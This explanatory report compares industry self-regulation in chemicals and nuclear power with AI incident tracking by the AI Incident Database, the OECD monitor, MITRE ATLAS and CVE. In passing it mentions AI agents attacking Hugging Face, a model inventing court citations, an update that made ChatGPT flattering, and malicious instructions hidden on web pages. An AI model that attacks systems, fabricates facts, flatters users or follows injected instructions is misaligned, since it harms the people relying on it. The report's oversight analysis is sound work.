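Adverse selection also makes the program's effect hard to measure. If companies that find it difficult to cut pollution are the ones that join, members will compare poorly with non-members even if membership helps them. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to separate the effect of membership from this selection with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join. If Dow joins, its Louisiana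 plant becomes a member plant too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar non-member plants comes closer to isolating the effect of membership.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the program. Average pollution fell by 4% a year over the period, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of average reductions. The size of this effect is uncertain. In the draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, the main estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a range from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase. Neither version shows the substantial reduction the program was supposed to deliver.

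### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, which still saved an estimated $180 million a year. The larger estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the same study reports a drop of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the program's codes. If those are a subset of all accidents, other accidents must have increased.

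Self-interest could explain why the program worked for accidents and failed for pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its own workers, so the company has a strong reason to follow good advice on preventing one. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Peer pressure may also have helped. Executives of leading chemical firms pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes, according to an analysis cited by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

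The association eventually responded to its critics. When Lenox presented further research in 2002, a defender of the program replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security program. From 2005, members also had to hire accredited auditors to certify their management systems every three years.

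Certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

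The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft that a company had to show it had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing progress, but the standard did not require any particular level of emissions. An auditor working this way could certify that the health chatbot company has a procedure for reviewing medical advice without checking the doses the chatbot recommends. Li and colleagues found in a 2014 draft that membership did not significantly reduce accidents between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

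By 2002 government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original Responsible Care program, up from 13% in 1988, according to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues. The program evidently did not prevent regulation, though it may have delayed some of it. Electric utilities offer a worse precedent. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, they opposed rules on toxic coal ash and relied on a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency then backed away from regulating the ash. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

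### Inspection by peers in the nuclear industry

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's standard account of INPO, describes a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, when each company's future depended on how safely the others ran their reactors. Rees reports that before the accident the utilities had operated in isolation from one another.

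The Deepwater Horizon commission, which drew on Rees, described INPO's methods as they stood around 2010. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked into maintenance, training and management. Writing up and discussing the results took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

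INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant operational problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s. At dinner that evening, INPO publicly congratulated the plants with a 1.

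The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage at the plants, could look at the ratings once a year and charged highly rated sites less. No utility ever left INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its coverage.

INPO shared lessons with the whole industry after removing plant names, and kept each plant's grade from the public. Staff could therefore speak more freely to inspectors, but people living near a badly run plant did not learn its grade. In 1985 a review commissioned by the utilities recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the industry rejected the idea.

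Confidentiality had a limit, however, because INPO met the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. This mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. The operator's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and increasingly detailed letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the operator's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's pressure worked, but the process took more than three years and involved a government order.

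The nuclear industry's safety record improved over INPO's first 30 years. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the commission reports a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. INPO's contribution is harder to establish than Responsible Care's effect on pollution, because every utility belonged to INPO, which left no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. The commission concludes only that INPO appears to have helped.

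INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to disaster after severe corrosion of its reactor vessel head. INPO's standards are supposed to be considerably higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the NRC's standards must already have fallen below INPO's. The nuclear engineer David Lochbaum (2008) argues that effective enforcement by INPO would have stopped the plant's decline before it fell below the NRC's standards.

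### Why the nuclear program had more force

INPO began with far fewer companies than the chemical industry has, and most chemical firms never joined Responsible Care. Twenty-six chief executives can meet in one room, and each will notice if another's company fails to improve.

Companies in each industry shared a reputation, so a common threat alone cannot explain the different results. But nuclear operators stood to lose more from each other's failures. They needed the public to tolerate nuclear power, and another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. A chemical company's routine emissions rarely did comparable damage to its competitors. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its industry's reputation by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution.

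INPO's inspectors examined how people ran the plant, and poor results could cost a utility money or end an executive's career. Responsible Care could expel members but did not, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. INPO had less need to impose penalties itself, because the insurer and the NRC could do so.

King and Lenox, citing Rees, describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored INPO knew that the NRC might find out and could close its plant. The NRC was not enough on its own, since it already existed when the reactor at Three Mile Island melted down. INPO's advantage was partly its expertise. It paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which a government agency could rarely do, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

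These two cases suggest that self-regulation works when a small group of companies shares a serious risk, lets competent outsiders or peers inspect its work, and faces penalties backed by a credible public regulator. We can't tell from them which condition matters most, because INPO had all of them and Responsible Care had few. The conditions can also weaken. In 2026 the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University warned that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence, and suggested that INPO could publicly defend the need for a strong regulator.

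### Could frontier AI developers copy INPO?

Frontier AI developers easily meet the first condition, since there are fewer leading laboratories than there were nuclear utilities. They also share some of the risk. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, state legislators called for a pact covering all frontier laboratories, including those that had done nothing wrong. But a customer who loses confidence in one chatbot can switch to another the same day, so one company's failure can also benefit its rivals.

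Inspection has begun in a limited form, with Anthropic and OpenAI promising to admit outside evaluators. Pooled funding like INPO's could make such evaluators harder to pressure. Every utility paid INPO according to the number of reactors it owned, whereas Anthropic hired Accenture under its own contract. With pooled funding, no single company could punish a harsh inspector by taking its business elsewhere. Some conflict of interest would remain, a concern the Union of Concerned Scientists has also raised about INPO.

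Penalties are the weakest part of the voluntary approach to AI safety. No AI company's pledge ties its insurance to a safety rating, and the UK's AI Security Institute cannot order a company to hold back a model. The agency that Amodei has proposed, with the power to block dangerous models, would be closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Even with such an agency, there is good reason to doubt that the nuclear model would transfer to AI. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so lending an engineer to inspect another company's plant carried little commercial risk. An engineer on loan from Google to inspect OpenAI would see what OpenAI most wants to hide from Google. The same worry arose when the Deepwater Horizon commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling. Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, warned that the plan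 could run into trouble if companies thought inspections might reveal their technical secrets to one another. The commission still thought the idea worth pursuing, but with a different structure to protect trade secrets. AI companies could use permanent inspectors who work for none of them, but they would then lose much of the learning that INPO's exchange of staff made possible.

Inspectors also need to know what good practice looks like. Nuclear plants use a small number of known designs, so a lesson from one reactor often applies to another. AI models change every few months, and a company could release several generations between inspections on INPO's schedule. Researchers also still disagree about how to test for some of the most serious dangers. AI inspectors may therefore fall back on checking procedures, which is roughly what Responsible Care's auditors did.

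Membership would also be harder to enforce in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear plants in the United States need federal permission to operate, and no utility could easily do without INPO. An AI developer that disliked its grade could leave a voluntary body and keep operating, and an American body would have little influence over developers in China or France.

Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that the results of self-regulation in AI would also depend on who suffers from a failure. AI companies have strong reasons of their own to prevent the theft of their models, and could probably learn a lot from one another about how to do it. But if a health chatbot recommends the wrong dose for a child, the harm falls on people outside the company, which may never hear of it. This kind of failure is more like pollution, where Responsible Care did worst.

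Finally, INPO was slow to become effective, and the commission dates INPO's real authority from the dismissals at Peach Bottom, nine years after its founding. AI can change a great deal in that time, as OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model nine years before the attack on Hugging Face.

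## The AI Incident Database

The editors of the AI Incident Database cannot enter AI companies and read their records, as INPO's inspectors could at nuclear plants. They therefore work almost entirely from what journalists, courts and the companies themselves make public.

### From a spreadsheet to a nonprofit

McGregor began in 2018 with a spreadsheet and had to decide what to call the events in it. He recounted in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that "accidents" and "failures" left out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" were not events, and "crashes" was too narrow. He chose "incidents" because it covered everything he wanted, so the database includes both robotaxi collisions and deepfake scams.

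The database opened to the public in November 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022). Staff at the Partnership on AI contributed early on. McGregor and others later founded the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, to run it. After its funding increased fivefold, the Collaborative had finished hiring a small team across California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam by July 2022, as Schwartz (2022) reported in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*. In 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, took over development of the software. The Collaborative kept responsibility for the data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024).

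### How a news story becomes a record

On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings, and opposing lawyers found errors in it. On April 18, Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, apologized to the judge and acknowledged that some of the errors were AI "hallucinations", or material the AI had made up. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) covered the apology, as did Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian.

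Anyone can submit such an article through a form on the database's website, giving its title, author, date and full text. Each submission becomes a report. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is one source document, from an incident, which is the event the sources describe. The Reuters, Times and Guardian articles are therefore three reports of one incident. If the judge later fined the firm, an article about the fine would become a fourth report of the same incident.

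An editor then decides whether the event qualifies. The database defines an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The editor checks that a specific event did harm or nearly did, that an identifiable AI system helped cause it, and that at least one source supports both points. The AI doesn't have to be the only cause, but the harm must be one that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion qualifies because the false citations reached a court. If a lawyer at the firm had caught them in a draft, there would normally be no incident.

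When an AI-generated image of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket fooled thousands of people, staff and volunteers debated whether satire could count as harm, according to the Mozilla Foundation, which has funded the Collaborative. By 2022 the editors had a backlog of submissions about risks that had not yet harmed anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category for these, called "issues". It also introduced "variants", which are further events with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm.

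If the event qualifies and has no record yet, the editor creates one with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Four more fields cover who developed the AI system, who used it, whom it harmed and which systems were involved. The motion became the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1558* (2026), edited by Daniel Atherton. The record lists Sullivan & Cromwell and Dietderich among the users, and the court, the liquidators and another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, among those harmed. Boies Schiller Flexner's own allegedly AI-assisted brief in a different case is Incident 1555. The developer field contains only "Generative AI developers", because editors may not guess at a company not named in the sources.

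The last step is classification, for which the database has several taxonomies, or sets of categories. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the harm. Two annotators independently classify each incident and others review their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Another taxonomy, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what the system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. The page for Incident 1558 shows no labels from either taxonomy.

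In the invented case of the health chatbot, the child's overdose would clearly count as an incident, provided that somebody published an account of it. The case of the mother who checked the label is borderline. Editors count a near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage, as her check did, but they usually treat a wrong answer that nobody relied on as a product error. In practice, they would probably never hear about her case.

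### Size, staff and money

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. McGregor's count had reached 6,173 reports by May 2026. In mid-November the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828. The database probably holds slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

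The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but it depends heavily on one person. Its *About* page names only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. It credits Atherton, who has a doctorate in English and also teaches at Georgetown, with 902 new incidents, around half of the collection. "Anonymous" comes second with 156.

The database reached more than 400,000 active users in 2025. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) describes a tight budget and hosting costs that jumped in December 2025. The month before, visitors had downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. He doubts that philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance, so he is looking for sponsors among companies that sell governance and compliance services.

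Trustible (2026), which sells AI governance software, leads the first group of sponsors and promised to play no part in editorial decisions. McGregor's offer to sponsors, however, included "direct input into the development of the database". The two statements are compatible if the input concerns matters such as software features. But a company that sells protection against AI failures benefits when failures look common, so the editors' independence will need watching. INPO, by comparison, could rely on payments from every utility in its industry.

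### Influence on the OECD and others

McGregor's most important claim for the database is that it influenced the OECD's common reporting framework, a list of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. He says the framework in turn prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and ISO, an international one. The AI Incident Database also acknowledged in 2022 that the OECD's efforts to agree on a definition had greatly influenced its own. The OECD did not adopt the database's broader view of what an incident is. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the framework uses the OECD's own definition, which covers only harm that has occurred.

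Journalists use the database too, sometimes with more confidence than its editors might want. In early 2026 Atherton wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later a Guardian headline said a study had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), including McGregor, treat the blog post being called a study as a sign of how much the public wants such judgments.

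The database was created to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes, and none of these successes is evidence that they now repeat fewer. A better test would be whether engineers have changed products after reading about incidents elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting incident information does not by itself reduce risk.

### Two other collections

The OECD runs its own AI Incidents Monitor. A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, is independent of both.

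| Collection | What counts as an incident | Harm that did not happen | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Includes near harms; lists mere risks as "issues" | Public submissions and editors' own research; people review each one |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | An event in which AI leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Lists it separately as "hazards" | Software finds and classifies news articles |
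| AIAAIC repository | A sudden public event that takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Includes potential harm | Includes public submissions |

In September 2026 the OECD monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from how the two select entries. That month the monitor included a news story in which China's minister of state security warned of threats from AI. An editor at the AI Incident Database would have left it out because a general warning is not a specific event. The AIAAIC definition ties incidents most closely to publicity, since an event must become public to count as one.

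Merging the collections does not solve the problem. In October 2026 a German company launched a register that combines seven of them into 25,824 records, but Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* points out that several records can describe the same event.

### Why the count cannot measure the rate of harm

The database is growing faster than it used to. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton's later roundups listed 108 for the following three months and 148 for May to July 2026. In the next three and a half months, the numbering advanced by another 210. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use leads to harm, and what share of the harm reaches the database, so this growth alone doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous.

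Suppose, with invented figures, that health chatbots become more popular and also safer, while journalists grow more interested in them:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about medicine doses | 1 million | 4 million |
| Harmful errors per million conversations | 100 | 50 |
| Total harmful errors | 100 | 200 |
| Share that reaches the database | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 20 |

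Recorded incidents quadruple, although the risk in any one conversation has halved. Total harm has doubled, which matters a great deal to the hospitals, so a rising count is worth investigating, but you can't tell from the count alone which of the three factors has changed.

People still misread the count. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) took the 346 incidents recorded for 2025 as a sign that safeguards were struggling to keep pace with misuse. The article also counted 35 incidents that named ChatGPT, compared with 11 each for Grok, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT has far more users than Grok, so these figures do not show which chatbot is safer.

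Incidents also differ greatly in size. Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. In Incident 1477, scammers targeted a Florida couple with an AI-generated image of their missing puppy. The database counts each as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated or widespread harm from one AI model among the field's unsolved problems.

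The database's contents also depend on where its editors look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had seen reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backward through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of frequency. If one editor's search in one small country can turn up 15 incidents, there are probably many elsewhere that nobody has looked for. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harm inside private organizations.

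Abraham and colleagues measured how much press coverage can distort the record of AI incidents. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. The researchers compared those reports with the database's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant correlation either.

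The researchers then sorted the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", using each source separately. The two sources agreed on 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the database because its series seems to include crashes outside California and some involving Tesla's driver assistance. The paper also reports 85 months for a period of only 74. Neither problem seems large enough to turn such a weak correlation into a strong one.

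California's mileage figures make it possible to calculate an incident rate. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, since a trend at least that large would appear by chance about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents, which is plausible but unproven.

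They propose that panels of experts judge which phase a type of harm has reached, much as health agencies did with incomplete case counts during the pandemic. They read the reports on self-driving cars and identified the main turning points as the arrival of Waymo and Cruise in California and Cruise's later withdrawal. But they already knew how events had turned out, so this is weak evidence that a panel could recognize a new danger in time.

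### Near misses, causes and categories

The database accepts near misses, but events that harm nobody rarely make the news. Its rules also exclude some of the most instructive near misses. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't, even though other manufacturers might want to know how close the safeguard came to failing. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

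Press reports also contain little about technical causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups: factors in the system itself, such as its training data; factors in the situation, such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page; and the agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. Voluntary databases usually lack this material because it can be sensitive.

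Incident 1558 is typical in this respect. According to its record, Sullivan & Cromwell's staff had not followed the firm's policies on AI use and checking citations, which is useful for other law firms to know. But the record omits which AI model the lawyers used and what they asked it to do, so the model's developer could learn little from it. Better access to such details would not always reveal an incident's cause. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in 2025, even OpenAI was unsure which of several changes was responsible.

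Incomplete classification makes it harder to find patterns across incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database. A search for incidents with a particular technical cause will therefore miss any that nobody has labeled. Sidhu and colleagues do not object to having several taxonomies, because a list of harms and a list of causes serve different purposes.

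Automation may close part of this gap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate project that uses language models to classify the database's incidents under five taxonomies. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page reports that the models agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, a model working from a news article cannot identify a cause that the article does not report.

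### Why companies and governments have not joined in

McGregor chose the name "Collaborative" because he expected companies and governments to collect their own incident data and share it. In June 2026 he conceded that this shared system had not developed as he had hoped, and he gave separate explanations for companies and governments.

Legal risk discourages companies from recording failures. Anyone who sues over a defective product has to prove harm, and an incident record documents it. McGregor thinks the risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies do keep user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but they avoid describing them as harm.

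This explanation is plausible, but McGregor does not test it directly, for example by comparing companies that face many lawsuits with companies that face few. Companies would have reason to keep quiet even if nobody could sue them, because publishing a failure helps their rivals. A court can also demand a complaint log, so avoiding the word "incident" gives only limited protection. The California collision reports are the best evidence on how much liability matters. Operators of self-driving cars can expect lawsuits after serious crashes, yet they report collisions because the state penalizes those that don't. Liability may explain why companies do not volunteer information, but it does not prevent a reporting law from working.

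McGregor argues that governments face a political obstacle because powerful companies will resist the collection of data on harm, which can increase their liability. He notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which collects data on dangerous products in the United States, had to fight for its authority, which remains contested. By contrast, governments have collected data on computer security flaws for decades, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public.

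Here too California is a partial counterexample, since it has collected safety data on self-driving cars for years. Its SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also require reports of some serious harms. But self-driving cars, unlike chatbots, need the state's permission to operate. The newer laws cover only the gravest events, as McGregor points out. He seems right that security data is easier to collect, but wrong if he means that collecting safety data is politically impossible.

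He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. He is working on such a design with Arcadia Impact, an AI governance organization. The health chatbot company could then add a question about the medicine's strength without circulating a frank account of the overdose. This would protect its own users, but a dozen other products with the same flaw would remain unfixed. This approach could also make it harder for the child's parents to prove what the company knew. Companies also don't notice every incident themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

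McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, label them explicitly as such, and expand later. He welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill in Congress that would open a path to federal incident reporting. The drawback is that this approach would leave out many incidents at first. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, Atherton grouped only 11, or 7%, under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The share would be larger if governments also counted tricking a hosted model into doing something its maker forbids as a security incident, as McGregor suggests. Even then, the dosing error would not count, because nobody attacked the chatbot.

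Governments could collect some safety data without disputes over other people's liability. McGregor observed in his May talk that governments are large users of AI and have their own interest in recording its accidents and malfunctions. For example, an agency that buys a chatbot for its benefits office could make incident reports a condition of the contract.

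## MITRE's ATLAS and the sharing of AI security incidents

MITRE already collects the kind of security data that McGregor advises governments to start with. Its ATLAS catalog describes how people attack AI systems, and since 2024 MITRE has also run a confidential exchange through which companies can learn from each other's incidents.

### What ATLAS contains

MITRE and Microsoft released a forerunner of ATLAS in the fall of 2020 with IBM, Nvidia, Airbus and other partners. They modeled it on ATT&CK, an older MITRE catalog of the ways hackers break into ordinary computer networks.

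ATLAS is a table whose columns are tactics, the goals an attacker pursues at different stages, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. Each column lists techniques, which are general methods of reaching that goal. The catalog also includes mitigations, which make techniques harder to use, and case studies, which trace an attack step by step and match the steps with techniques. In September 2025, ATLAS began to label techniques by the strength of the evidence behind them, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The label "feasible", for example, means a technique has worked in a research setting. A security team with little time can use the labels to start with the better-established threats.

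One case study concerns Ray, a program that companies use to run AI workloads on many computers at once. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) reports that attackers exploited a weakness in Ray for seven months, stealing sensitive information and mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. It cites an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time. Security scans had not checked for the weakness because people still disagreed over whether it was a flaw or an intended feature.

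MITRE (2021) started the ATLAS website with 13 case studies. By September 2025 there were 33, and EC-Council, which trains security professionals, has since counted 57. This growth doesn't measure how common attacks are, for much the same reasons as with the AI Incident Database. Also, some case studies describe red-teaming exercises, in which nobody was harmed.

Much of the recent expansion came from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research group whose members include banks, security firms and Microsoft. According to the Center's *2025 Impact Report*, members pay for its research, and 17 of them joined its AI security project. MITRE's announcements about ATLAS do not specify who pays for the catalog's basic upkeep. As with INPO, an industry is paying to learn about its own dangers, but the Center publishes its results for everyone and does not inspect its members.

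### A confidential exchange

Public case studies cover only incidents that someone is willing to disclose. To learn about others, MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024, after working with more than 15 companies, including Intel, JPMorgan Chase and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can report an attack or accident involving AI through a website. A community of trusted members receives the anonymized reports, and MITRE considers submitting organizations for membership.

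Sharing incident reports only with contributors addresses the collective action problem more directly than a public database does, because companies cannot learn from their rivals' reports without contributing. Once a company has joined, however, it has less incentive to report unless MITRE expects members to keep doing so.

MITRE also tried to make it easier for companies to take part. Christina Liaghati, who worked on the initiative, said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) that anonymity spares companies from worrying about their reputations, and that MITRE deliberately required few fields. A short form attracts more reports, but each may contain less about what went wrong. Colter and colleagues themselves consider it vital to know which parts of the AI system an incident affected, who the attacker was and how the victim noticed.

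It is hard to tell whether the exchange works, because MITRE does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many organizations belong, or whether any of them fixed something because of a report. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) named faster incident sharing as one of four goals for that year. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) listed the Center's goals for AI security as expanding ATLAS, building tools on it and identifying malicious uses of AI. Incident sharing was no longer among them, although the Center's impact report still invites companies to take part.

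*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes what the AI security project had achieved by May 2026: more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies, and a first "Rapid Response Report", part of a faster process for analyzing major incidents. It gives no number for shared incidents. A total would not identify anyone, though confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the reports themselves. Perhaps few companies have reported incidents, or perhaps MITRE has not thought to publish the number.

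More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important way to improve AI security. The paper concludes that when one organization discovers a failure, others often don't learn of it until it recurs, because existing channels were not built for sharing AI incidents between competing laboratories. It recommends a dedicated center like those in finance, energy and health care. Several of its authors have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for companies that sell AI security services.

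### How a software flaw gets its number

Colter and colleagues compare the exchange with the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public register of software security flaws that MITRE has run since 1999. MITRE runs the list for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Suppose a researcher finds that outsiders can read patient records in a hospital's scheduling software. She first reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. Several hundred organizations, including most large software companies, are authorized to assign CVE numbers, usually for flaws in their own products. If the maker is one of them, it reserves a number consisting of the year and a serial number. Otherwise, she can ask another authorized organization, or MITRE as a last resort. The maker then prepares a fix while both keep the flaw secret. When the fix is ready, they disclose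 the flaw, and the CVE record gives a short description, the affected versions and links to more information. The hospital's security scanner can now check for the flaw, and everyone discussing it can be sure they mean the same one.

The researcher normally sets a deadline so the maker can't delay forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, generally gives makers 90 days before it publishes. If a maker doesn't answer, or if many products share the flaw, a coordination center can step in. The oldest, at Carnegie Mellon University, contacts the affected companies and helps them release their fixes together.

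Companies accept this system largely because they can't count on a flaw staying secret. Outsiders can take software apart, so another researcher or a criminal may find the same flaw. A company that cooperates gains time and some control over how the flaw is described, and its customers learn which update they need. A CVE record also describes a defect without saying that anyone was harmed, which makes it less risky in court than an account of an incident.

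Comparing MITRE's AI exchange with CVE is a little misleading, because CVE records are public and describe flaws, whereas reports to the exchange are confidential and describe incidents. CVE's success is good evidence that companies will tolerate a public register of security flaws, but much weaker evidence that they will report their own incidents, which outsiders may never discover.

### A worldwide register on one contract

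On April 15, 2025, MITRE sent the CVE program's board a letter warning that its government contract to run the program would expire the next day. The letter became public, and security teams around the world had to consider what to do if new records stopped appearing. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and the service continued without a break.

An agency could end CVE by letting a contract run out, even though Congress had not voted to end the program and nobody had shown that it was failing. Public money had kept CVE free to use and fairly independent of software makers, but it had also made a service that the whole world relied on dependent on one funder.

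Some board members responded by announcing a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, so that the program would not depend on a single government sponsor. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database the following month. A second register is a useful backup, but if several registers number flaws independently, one flaw can get several names, which is the confusion CVE was created to end. Payments from many companies, as at INPO, would also spread the financial risk, but they would give software makers more influence over the register of their own flaws.

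### Which AI failures fit

Suppose the health chatbot has a bug that lets one parent read another's conversations. This is an ordinary security flaw, and CVE can handle it. A CVE number is less useful here than for the hospital's software, because the company fixes the chatbot on its own servers and parents have nothing to install. But in 2024 Microsoft began issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services that required no action from customers.

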